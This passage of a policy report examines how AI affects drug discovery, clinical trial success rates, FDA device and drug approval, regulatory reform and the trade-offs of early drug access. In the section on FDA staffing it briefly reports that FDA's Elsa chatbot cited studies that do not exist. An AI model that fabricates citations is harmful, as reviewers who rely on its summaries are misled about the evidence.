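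AI may not deserve much of the credit for the pill. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that works on AI for drug companies, the pill came from Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, which started work around 2016. They used free energy perturbation, which calculates from physics how a small change to a molecule will affect how tightly it binds to a protein. This method is a simulation and does not learn from data. A computer did not discover the target either. Bristol Myers Squibb developed deucravacitinib against the same immune-system protein, TYK2, and won approval in 2022.

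Companies apply the label "AI-discovered" to very different projects. In some, AI picks the target protein and designs the molecule, while in others it only helps chemists screen compounds or predict a protein's shape. Neither FDA's approval records nor the US trial registry shows whether a company used AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

Whether FDA has approved an AI drug therefore depends on the definition. On 23 September 2026 FDA approved lirafugratinib for bile duct cancer. Its original developer, Relay Therapeutics, lists it among the programmes of its Dynamo drug-design platform. IntuitionLabs counts Relay as an AI-native company in one survey, but says in the other, updated three weeks after the approval, that no AI-discovered drug has won full FDA approval. By a loose definition, FDA has already approved the first AI drug, but if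 AI must have both picked the target and designed the molecule, the most advanced candidate is still in phase 3.

### How AI drugs do in trials

In the most careful recent count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, Haque and Sai-Palm found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed phase 2. Other trackers, using their own definitions, put the total at 173 or more.

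In 2023, AI-discovered molecules made up about 1% of drugs in clinical development (67 of 6,147). The trial system has not yet faced a surge of AI drugs, so nobody has seen how it would cope.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI produces better drugs. It found that 80–90% of molecules from biotech companies built around AI succeeded in phase 1, against 40–65% for the industry historically. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 molecules in the sample succeeded. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

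The comparison is uncertain too, since FDA's public guide gives a phase 1 success rate of about 70% for all drugs. If AI drugs were no better than that, 21 or more of 24 would succeed about 4% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the choice of projects might explain the result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI projects pursue familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Much of the outcome data also comes from the companies' own announcements, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

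Success in phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, phase 1 mainly tests how the body handles a drug and whether people tolerate it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293, for example, met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for itch and inflammation. Recursion's drug for a blood vessel disorder also proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Recursion dropped it in May 2025.

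Jayatunga and colleagues found a phase 2 success rate of about 40% for AI drugs, which they considered normal for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook compared the same 40% with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI drugs do better. The 40% represents only four successes in ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Reliably telling 40% from 29% would take about 140 completed phase 2 programmes.

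Newer data show much the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a small set of young companies' projects that IQVIA had verified as using AI. Over the latest three years, 75% succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' projects without AI. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare.

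If these patterns hold, AI will mainly reduce the number of phase 1 trials needed per approved drug, and those are the cheapest trials. Suppose 85 of every 100 candidates pass phase 1 instead of 50, and later success rates stay the same. Companies would get 70% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but they would also have to run 70% more phase 2 and phase 3 trials, so each approved drug would need as many of those larger trials as before.

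Phase 1 trials still matter for computer-designed drugs. Schrödinger, whose methods helped produce zasocitinib, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients in the phase 1 trial died from the treatment.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug that AI helped create from the start. Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. One of the company's AI programs identified TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, as the target, and another generated and improved molecules to block it. Insilico says that finding the target and the molecule took under 18 months. The drug entered phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after the company identified the target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging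 Pharmaceutical Technologies*.

The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at Chinese hospitals to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who got what. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. This is promising because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and three months is short for a disease that progresses over years.

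Insilico presented these results at a conference in spring 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* that year. The first patient joined phase 3 more than a year later, on 9 September 2026. That trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year and analysis and review take another, approval in China could come in late 2029. The table compares this timeline with the usual one. The usual laboratory time comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, and the other figures are rounded from studies of trial length by Paul, DiMasi, Wong and others.

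| Stage | Rentosertib | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Target to first human trial | About 2.5 years | 3–6 years |
| First human trial to start of phase 3 | Over 4 years | 4–6 years |
| Phase 3 and review | About 3 years, if all goes well | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, rentosertib will take about ten years to develop. Without AI, it might have taken 10.5 to 13.5 years, so AI made the whole process at most about 1.35 times as fast. The last stage may be fairly short, but more because of the disease than because of AI. Doctors can measure lung capacity in every patient, so the trial can be small.

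American patients may wait longer because FDA is reluctant to rely on trials from a single foreign country. In 2022 it turned down the lung cancer drug sintilimab partly because its maker had tested it only in China.

Even the laboratory stage can be slow. Haque and Sai-Palm found that the typical company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first phase 1 trial, though that includes time spent building its technology. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not reported testing a molecule in people by the end of July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had first expected trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026.

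### What FDA asks about AI in a drug application

The FDA has no separate standard for drugs designed by AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications does not cover early discovery. Reviewers judge a molecule by its trials and do not need to know how the company found it.

The draft instead covers AI that produces evidence about safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA drew on experience with more than 500 applications containing AI between 2016 and 2023. Under the draft, a company should state what question its model is used to answer, how much the decision depends on the model's output, and how much harm a wrong output could do. FDA expects more proof as that reliance and potential harm increase. For example, a model might predict which patients in a trial have a low risk of a dangerous side effect and can go home after a dose. If nobody checks the predictions, a mistake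 could kill a patient, so the company would need strong evidence that they are reliable.

This guidance matters more for trial length than anything FDA might say about drug design, because it would apply to the AI predictions that could replace some trial patients. Roland still described it as a draft in May 2026, so companies that want to use such methods know roughly what FDA will ask but not what it will accept. Stern's findings on devices suggest that clear guidelines would speed up approvals.

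### Sixteen hundred devices, mostly without trials

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by June 2026 (Alshahrani 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* notes that an early review found 64 such devices through 2020. FDA authorised 331 in 2025, a record according to MedTech Dive and about seven times the number of novel drugs it approved that year. FDA says the list is incomplete, and it sometimes adds older devices. That may be why another study counted 1,357 in December 2025, about a hundred more than Shermatov and colleagues found in the same month.

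IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* reports that 96.2% of FDA-authorized AI devices have 510(k) clearance. Forty devices used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and only 21 went through premarket approval. More than three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology, where they might flag a possible stroke on a scan so that a doctor reads that scan first.

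Few of these devices have evidence from prospective studies, which collect new data as patients are treated. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Thirty of those trials were prospective. Three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, and most of the others measured accuracy. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, 3 had a registered trial.

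These figures probably understate the amount of testing, because Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only trials linked from FDA's summary pages. But an earlier study of 691 devices similarly found that 1.6% cited a randomised trial and under 1% reported patient outcomes, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Companies usually test their software, but on old data. Among AI devices for orthopaedic surgery, 68.6% had a retrospective test, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% had no clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. In a retrospective test, the company runs its software on stored scans and compares its answers with diagnoses doctors have already made. This can take days, while a clinical trial can take years. It shows whether the software spots a fracture, but not whether doctors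 who use it treat patients better or start to overlook what the software misses.

Not every device needs a trial. If software only measures an angle on an X-ray, comparing its measurements with careful human ones may be enough. Trial evidence matters more for software that affects who gets treated, because a more sensitive program may also lead to more biopsies of healthy people.

Recalls give a rough idea of how often AI devices go wrong. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The study of 691 devices found recalls for 5.8%, mostly because of software faults. A recall doesn't necessarily mean that patients were harmed, since a company can often fix a program with an update. But nobody will recall a device for missing tumours unless someone compares its readings with what later happens to patients.

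### Updates and software that FDA does not review

FDA's device rules assume that a product stays largely the same after clearance, so they work poorly for software that is updated often. In 2022 Congress addressed this by allowing predetermined change control plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the company describes in its original application which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

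A maker of lung-scan software could, for instance, promise to retrain its program on new scans twice a year and to release an update only if it finds at least as many tumours on a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. FDA reviews the method once instead of every version. The scheme relies on the test scans, so if they do not resemble the scans of patients at a particular hospital, an update could pass the test and still do worse there.

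FDA does not review much of the other software that doctors use. A 2016 law put several kinds outside its authority, including administrative software, electronic patient records and wellness apps unrelated to disease. The law also excluded software that advises doctors if it meets certain conditions, such as letting the doctor check the reasons for its advice. Developers can find it hard to tell whether a product is excluded. FDA has recently loosened its guidance on wellness products and advice software, and has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from review before sale.

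The sepsis alert from Epic, which makes hospital record systems, shows what can go wrong without review. Hospitals used it without FDA clearance to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. More than half of US hospitals had installed it. A test on past patient records by someone other than Epic would have revealed the problem, so even modest outside checks can be valuable.

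Congress has asked FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, some groups want new rules for AI, while others think the current ones are flexible enough.

### Generative AI

None of the 1,614 devices on FDA's list uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list's rapid growth therefore comes mostly from narrower programs that read scans and heart signals. Forecasts of explosive growth concern much more general systems.

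The 510(k) route may be part of the reason, because a medical chatbot has no predicate. The first developer would have to use De Novo or premarket approval, and so would probably face the longer wait that Stern found for pioneers. A program that can answer any question in many ways is also much harder to test than one that marks a spot on a scan.

FDA is preparing for such products. In March 2026 it gave breakthrough designation, which brings extra advice during development, to a patient-facing application from RecoveryAI. In August, it published a discussion paper to seek views on how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). AI is also among its priorities for device guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Meanwhile, people can ask general-purpose chatbots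 for medical advice even though no product has been authorised for this.

### Why the software passes and the drugs wait

The difference comes from the evidence each set of rules requires. A company with new scan-reading software usually has to show that the software is similar to an older product, and it can get much of the evidence from stored scans. A company with a new drug has to show that the drug helps patients, and existing data cannot show how people will respond to a molecule nobody has taken. A doctor can also overrule the software, but cannot reverse a dose once a patient has taken it.

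AI devices show that approval need not limit the number of AI products when the evidence is quick to gather. They are weaker evidence that approving more products improves health, because few of them have outcome data. Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute this lack of data partly to incentives. Investors reward clearance, and some insurers pay for cleared devices without requiring proof of benefit, so a company gains little from running a trial after clearance.

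Drug companies might do the same if a drug needed only to pass phase 1. All ten AI drugs behind the 40% phase 2 figure could then have gone on sale, and doctors would have had no reliable way to tell the four that succeeded from the six that didn't.

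## How quickly approval rules change under pressure

Governments can change approval rules when delays do enough harm, and many good AI-made candidates would give them a reason to. The Covid-19 pandemic put the most pressure on those rules in recent decades. Competition between countries for clinical trials has put weaker but longer-lasting pressure on them, and the US government began to respond to it in 2026.

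### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine against it on 11 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Two vaccines reached Americans in December 2020, both made of messenger RNA, which the body's cells use to make a viral protein.

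| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First injection in a person | 23 April | 16 March |
| Start of phase 3 | 27 July | 27 July |
| First phase 3 results | 9 November | 16 November |
| Request to FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
| FDA authorisation | 11 December | 18 December |
| People in phase 3 | About 43,400 | About 30,400 |
| Covid cases, vaccine against placebo | 8 against 162 | 11 against 185 |

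Moderna took nine months from first injection to authorisation, the figure Amodei uses.

The companies saved time mostly by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Moderna began injecting volunteers before it knew how well the vaccine protected animals, and began phase 3 while phase 2 was still running. Both companies made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

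FDA shortened some steps too. It reviewed Pfizer's request for emergency authorisation in three weeks, compared with 6 to 10 months for an ordinary application. It also accepted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Full approval, based on longer follow-up, came in August 2021. FDA could act before full approval because a 2004 law, passed after the 2001 anthrax attacks, already allowed it to authorise unapproved products in an emergency.

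For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA still required large randomised trials with a placebo group, inspected manufacturing data and held a public meeting of outside advisers. It also kept the requirement for two months of follow-up, even though this made authorisation before the November 2020 election practically impossible and President Trump publicly complained about it.

Keeping phase 3 trials mattered. The German company CureVac had a messenger RNA vaccine that targeted the same viral protein and looked promising in early studies. But in a trial of about 40,000 people, it prevented only 48% of cases, and CureVac withdrew its application in 2021.

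FDA also relaxed the evidence it required for Covid treatments. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with Covid on very thin evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. By then a British trial called RECOVERY had found that the drug did not reduce deaths. RECOVERY was fast because doctors in ordinary hospitals only had to assign patients at random to one of several existing drugs or to usual care, and record little more than whether they survived. Within about three months of enrolling its first patient, the trial had also shown that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

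### Why it was hard to repeat

The Covid vaccines had advantages that few drugs have. Researchers had spent years on messenger RNA and on the related virus that causes MERS, so they knew which protein to copy and how to keep it stable. Thomas Bollyky, a health policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in 2026 that trial networks, innovative trial designs, FDA support and federal money had all contributed. In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (2026), he adds that the US will have that capacity in the next crisis only if it funds it between crises.

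The virus was also spreading fast. In Pfizer's placebo group, people caught Covid at a rate of about 7% a year, so the trial collected its 170 cases within months. If the rate had been 0.5%, the same trial would have needed about 15 times as many patient-years.

The US government also took on financial risk. It paid Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no US development money, but it had a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable if FDA authorised the vaccine. Companies normally bear these risks themselves, which is a large part of why they finish one phase before starting the next.

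Starting phase 3 before phase 2 ends wastes money if the drug then fails phase 2. In 2014–2021, 31% of drugs moved from phase 2 to phase 3, according to *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), a report from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support FDA. Suppose phase 3 costs $200 million. A company that didn't wait for phase 2 results would waste that money 69% of the time, or roughly $138 million per drug on average, and somewhat less if it could stop the phase 3 trial early. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate to 60%, the expected waste would fall to $80 million.

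This complicates Teslo's distinction between a trial's chance of success and its speed. Trials don't recruit patients faster when a drug is more likely to work, but the expected cost of overlapping the phases is lower. Companies currently spend well over a year per drug between trials, and they could skip much of that wait if they were confident in the drug. There is little sign of this so far, because AI-designed drugs have not clearly done better in phase 2.

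### Harms that appeared afterwards

The vaccines had rare side effects that the trials were too small to reveal. Oster and colleagues (2022) found about 106 reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys of 16 and 17. Very few of the 21,700 people who received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial were boys of that age, but even if all of them had been, one would expect only about two cases.

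Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused an unusual kind of blood clot in about three people per million doses. US authorities paused its use in April 2021, after six cases among nearly seven million doses. FDA restricted it a year later, by which time nine people had died from the clots.

Longer follow-up of the same trials would not have found these harms, because they mostly appeared within weeks of an injection. Finding them took millions of recipients and a system for reporting side effects. Reports to that system led to warnings about the clots within two months of the vaccine's authorisation, whereas Vioxx stayed on the market for more than five years. A government that shortens trials can make up for some of the lost safety data with such a system, at least for sudden and unusual harms.

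### Australia's notification system

Outside emergencies, the most direct pressure on regulators comes from other countries, because a company can choose where to run its first trial. Australia has been an attractive choice since 1991, when it introduced its Clinical Trial Notification scheme. Under it, a company sends its study plan and animal data to an ethics committee, which judges the science as well as the ethics. If the committee agrees, the company notifies the national regulator and can begin. The regulator doesn't review the data beforehand, though it can inspect the trial or stop it.

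The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, says in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that trials in Australia go from final study plan to first trial activity in under 70 days. That figure comes from Novotech, a company that runs trials there. Between 2006 and 2020, the early-stage share of Australian trials rose from 9% to 40%. The number of phase 1 cancer trials starting there each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022. Small North American companies sponsored most of those cancer trials, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation.

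The scheme was two decades old before this growth accelerated, so it can't be the whole explanation. In 2011 Australia began refunding more than 40% of small companies' research spending, which probably mattered a lot. Australia's ethics committees are also well staffed, and a country that copied only the notification form might overwhelm its own committees.

### China's reforms

China changed its rules much more. In 2015 it let foreign companies include Chinese hospitals in international trials and began clearing a large backlog of applications. In 2017 it adopted international standards for running trials. From 2018 its regulator cut the time to approve a first human trial from years to months and then weeks. In September 2025 it opened a 30-working-day route for trials of some innovative drugs, and companies that use it must promise to start their trial within 12 weeks.

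China's drug regulator also expanded its staff from about 200 reviewers in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024, an increase of about 31% a year. Without the new reviewers, shorter deadlines would probably have led to another backlog.

According to HHS, China registered more than 7,100 trials in 2024, 39% of the world's total and more than the United States. China's share is lower in other counts. Bollyky puts it at roughly 30% of trial starts in 2024, up from 1% in 2009, and Chinese companies started 32% of industry trials in 2025. The HHS count probably includes many trials that doctors run without a company, which Chinese rules make easier to do.

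Several other things changed alongside the rules. Beijing gave biotech firms tax holidays, cheap loans and discounted land. Specialised hospitals can enrol hundreds of patients at one site, many of them never treated before and so easier to study. Bollyky reports that early trials in China run three to five times as fast as American ones, at a third to half the cost, but nobody has separated the effect of the regulations from that of the other factors.

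Most of the growth in China's clinical trials comes from a new Chinese drug industry testing its own products at home. Chinese companies sponsored 77% of the trials that started in China in 2025, while American companies sponsored 11%. Chinese companies also ran 88% of their own trials only in China. American officials often describe trials as moving overseas, which fits Australia better than China. American start-ups still face Chinese competition, because large drug companies can license a Chinese molecule that already has human data instead of funding a slower start-up in the US.

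Quick trial starts have also come with weaker outside checks. Of 2,732 FDA inspections of trial conduct between 2016 and mid-2023, 20 took place in China and 2,541 in the United States. The FDA often learns of a Chinese first-in-human study only when the company submits the results, too late to protect the volunteers.

China's advantage seems to be mostly at the start of development. *New Analysis Shows China Has Outpaced the U.S*, from the American advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, found that China's regulator approved more cancer drugs than the FDA in each year from 2023 to 2025. But the FDA's reviews were a median of 182 days faster, and it approved five times as many drugs that were the first of their kind anywhere.

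### Operation TrialBlazer

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. The plan covers several agencies and mostly concerns the period before a drug's first human trial. In the US, an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for an early meeting with FDA and its application to begin human trials (an IND). After FDA's 30-day review of that application, ethics review and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months.

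A slow case takes about 800 days. FDA's own steps account for about 90 of them, with a wait of up to 60 days for the meeting and a 30-day review. Companies use much of the rest for animal studies and manufacturing tests, and would need some of that time under any rules, but FDA influences how much testing they think they need.

The plan's easiest measure is to tell companies which tests and paperwork they can skip. For example, some firms collect more than six months of data on a drug's stability in storage, when FDA only asks for data covering the length of the first study. Others describe their full commercial manufacturing process for a batch that will treat a few dozen people. FDA also says one animal species may be enough in some cases where companies have usually tested two.

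Other savings would come later in development. HHS cites one of its own studies, which found that 45% of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable. A related study estimated that simpler plans with fewer changes could cut the cost of bringing a drug to market by up to 22%, though the savings could be much smaller.

FDA expects companies to save 6 to 12 months before the first human trial. That would help, though at most it would match the small gain from instant review. The larger benefit may be that companies and their AI systems would get human data sooner, as Teslo argues.

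Part of the plan is a rule FDA has been considering for years, which would require trials at several hospitals to use a single ethics board. Currently, each hospital can insist on its own review. In 2016, Congress asked FDA to match its rules to those for federally funded research, and FDA proposed a single-board rule in 2022. The rule still hasn't taken effect, although hardly anyone defends having dozens of committees review the same document.

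### The expedited IND pilot

On 15 September, FDA (2026) opened applications for its expedited investigational new drug (IND) pilot, the main experiment in TrialBlazer. A company pairs with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials for drug makers. The institution advises on the animal studies, manufacturing and trial plan, but FDA still makes the decision.

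The company can also submit its filing in pieces, and FDA comments on each piece as it arrives. The animal data are usually ready first, then the manufacturing data, then the trial plan. Karim Mikhail, who runs FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, explains in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that the formal 30-day clock starts only with the last piece. He hopes that ethics boards will look at draft plans earlier and that hospitals will start on contracts before FDA has finished. If they do, the pilot could save more time outside FDA than inside it.

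Most objections concern the outside institutions. An institution that runs trials may gain work if the drug it is advising on goes ahead. The MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the goal but warns of conflicts of interest and of extra cost and complexity unless FDA defines the institutions' role clearly. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed. Drug companies' trade groups also asked for clearer guidance on what the institutions would do, according to *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026).

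Reviewers also have more work when they give more comments on more pieces. In *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (2026), FDA Law Blog asks whether the extra contact will save FDA's resources or only change when the agency needs them. Bollyky thinks TrialBlazer has good elements but doesn't fully address inadequate staffing, inconsistency and unpredictability at FDA.

The pilot has no results yet. Applications closed on 30 October, and FDA aims to choose participants by 18 December, according to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*. The companies file in 2027. FDA plans to look at the quality of filings, the number of trials it puts on hold, how early problems surface and the time to the first trial. Because the firms in the pilot applied to take part, they may be better prepared than the average company, so a fast result would be hard to interpret without a comparison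 group.

Congress may add financial pressure to develop drugs in the US. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), talks about renewing the user-fee law have covered incentives for US drug development and possibly higher fees for applications without American trial data. These measures would encourage companies to stay but would not make American trials faster.

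### One trial, and reviews in two months

FDA moved quickly, at least on paper, to make one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence its new default. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, two anonymous FDA sources told the news site STAT that the commissioner's push for the change contributed to the retirement of Richard Pazdur, who had led the drug centre for less than a month.

Asking for one trial instead of two will probably reduce trial enrollment and costs by less than one might expect, because many approvals already rested on a single study. The main savings would go to companies in areas where FDA still usually asked for two.

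In 2025, FDA announced vouchers that speed up the review of drugs that serve national priorities. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA's expedited drug reviews are hailed in some quarters* (2026) counted 17 vouchers in May, with three approvals and one rejection. Four decisions are too few to show whether quick reviews are less careful.

The voucher scheme survived the resignation of Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it, but critics object to how FDA chooses the recipients. Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil* calls the selection process opaque. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because the vouchers set a short review target for any drug that officials consider important enough, whereas ordinary reviews may be quick because the evidence is clear.

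### Fewer reviewers, and AI to help them

While FDA was promising faster service, its workforce shrank by about 20% through layoffs, early retirement and resignations. In July 2026 the drug centre was still 18% smaller than in late 2024, and the biologics centre was 16% smaller. Many managers with decades of experience took early retirement. PharmaVoice quotes a former official who worried that these were the people able to find a path for unusual applications.

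The FDA is hiring again to fill more than 1,000 open jobs, but a lawyer whom Bilodeau quotes doubts that the shortage will ease soon. The Senate has not yet confirmed a new commissioner, and the drug centre had three different heads in the second half of 2025.

Staff departures have had a surprisingly small effect on final reviews, since FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the drugs it approved in 2025. But that record leaves out applications still awaiting a decision, and many of the reviews began before the worst departures.

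Early advice seems to have suffered more. It has no deadline as visible as the one for a final decision, so short-staffed managers may neglect it first. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), based on interviews with eight company and institution leaders, reports that meetings had become slower and guidance worse for early- and mid-stage drugs, especially for small companies. Small companies gained most from FDA's advice under the breakthrough scheme, and TrialBlazer is meant to help them.

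Agency leaders have said that AI will let FDA do more with fewer people. In June 2025 the agency gave staff a chatbot called Elsa, which can summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels and write computer code. A month later CNN reported that some employees had found that it cited studies that don't exist. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reviewer still has to be able to check a summary against the original data.

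Reviewers met their deadlines in 2025 with fewer colleagues, but it is hard to tell how much AI helped, because they might have worked longer hours or put off early advice. AI reviewers would be most useful in a surge, because they could keep a tenfold increase in applications from stretching a ten-month review into a wait of several years.

Dropping unnecessary work helps too. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in 2025 that about 20% of the open investigational new drug applications (INDs) his staff had looked at could legally have been exempt, according to Bio.News' *CDER's George Tidmarsh chats with BIO CEO at PACE 2025*.

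### How long each change took

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| FDA reviews a Covid vaccine in three weeks | Under a year, using a 2004 law |
| China approves first human trials in weeks instead of years | Under ten years from 2015 |
| China has 1,300 drug reviewers instead of 200 | 7 years |
| FDA accepts bone density in place of fractures | 12 years |
| US user fees pay for faster review | About 25 years after reviews became slow |
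| FDA makes one pivotal trial the default | 29 years after a 1997 law allowed it in some cases |
| US requires one ethics board for a drug trial at many hospitals | Unfinished after 10 years |
| US lets companies start early trials by notification, as in Australia | Not adopted after 35 years |

The quick changes mostly used powers that officials already had. Guidance, pilots and vouchers need no vote in Congress, so FDA could introduce them within about a year, and a new commissioner can drop them just as easily. The slow changes needed a new law, agreement among hundreds of hospitals, or evidence that took years to collect. More pressure could speed up the legal changes, but the SABRE group still had to gather data from 52 trials before anyone could trust bone density to predict a drug's effect on fractures.

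None of these changes removed the wait for a disease to run its course. The Covid trials were short because infections came quickly, and Australia's system shortens only the time before a trial starts.

### Where a surge would get stuck first

If AI tripled the number of drugs ready for human testing within a few years, the first effect would probably be on reviewers' workload. If applications to start human trials (INDs) also tripled while FDA's drug centre stayed 18% smaller, each remaining employee would have about 3.7 times the earlier load. Exempting a fifth of the filings would reduce that to 2.9 times, still far too much without more staff or very good software. Since FDA has only 30 days to object to a first trial, the likely result is less careful reading, more holds, or even less time for advice.

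Companies could avoid some of this by starting in Australia or China. Governments can also pay for more reviewers, as the user-fee law and later China showed, but training a good reviewer takes years. A shortage of reviewers is therefore likely to come early, and to last a few years if a government pays to end it.

Hospitals and trial staff would be harder to expand. Companies worldwide started 4,393 trials in 2016 and a record 7,232 in 2021, partly because of Covid. They started 6,148 in 2025, so there is some spare capacity. But phase 3 starts grew by only about 7% a year between 2016 and 2021, and at that rate tripling them would take more than 15 years. Demand as well as capacity limited that growth, and well-funded companies could probably speed it up. However, phase 1 enrolment was already taking five months longer in 2023 than in 2019.

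Whether trials run short of patients depends on the disease. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, though more than 70% were willing. If a cancer has 20,000 new patients a year and each trial needs 500, 5% participation would fill two trials a year and 70% would fill 28. Many willing patients, though, won't meet a trial's conditions or don't live near a hospital that runs one. So for common diseases, the shortage is mostly of doctors and hospitals to enrol people.

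If a disease has 300 new patients a year, filling one 500-person trial would take a little over two years even if 70% of those patients joined. If AI produced ten promising drugs for that disease, companies would have to test them one after another, run much smaller trials, or compare several drugs against a shared placebo group, even with more reviewers and hospitals.

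## Weighing the cost of delay against the harm prevented

When ten promising drugs need the same few hundred patients, some may wait a decade for a full trial, and people will die in the meantime. If doctors could prescribe those drugs before the trials ended, they might save some of these people and harm others. Whether this would do more good than harm depends on how likely a drug is to work, how much it helps if it works, and how much harm it does if it doesn't.

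### The arithmetic for one drug

Let p be the chance that a drug is good. A good drug saves B lives a year, and a bad one costs H lives a year. Selling the drug for a year before its trial ends saves pB lives on average and costs (1 − p)H, so early sale pays if

p > H / (B + H)

If B is 1,000 and H is 500, the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. A drug with a 10% chance of being good would on average save 100 lives and cause 450 deaths in each year of early sale, so patients are better off waiting. A drug with a 50% chance would save 500 lives and cause 250 deaths.

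The threshold doesn't depend on the number of drugs. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, waiting would cause ten times as many deaths and testing would prevent ten times as many, so the threshold would stay at one third.

This arithmetic assumes that the trial continues while the drug is on sale, but it might not, because patients who can buy a drug have little reason to join a trial in which they may get a placebo. Suppose the trial takes three years and patients would use a good drug for ten years after that. If the trial finishes, doctors stop using a bad drug. If early sale ends the trial, nobody finds out that the drug is bad, and it stays in use for all 13 years. The table shows the average number of lives saved over the 13 years.

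| Chance that the drug is good | Wait for the trial | Sell now, trial finishes | Sell now, trial never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | −50 | −4,550 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,750 | 3,250 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 10,100 | 9,100 |

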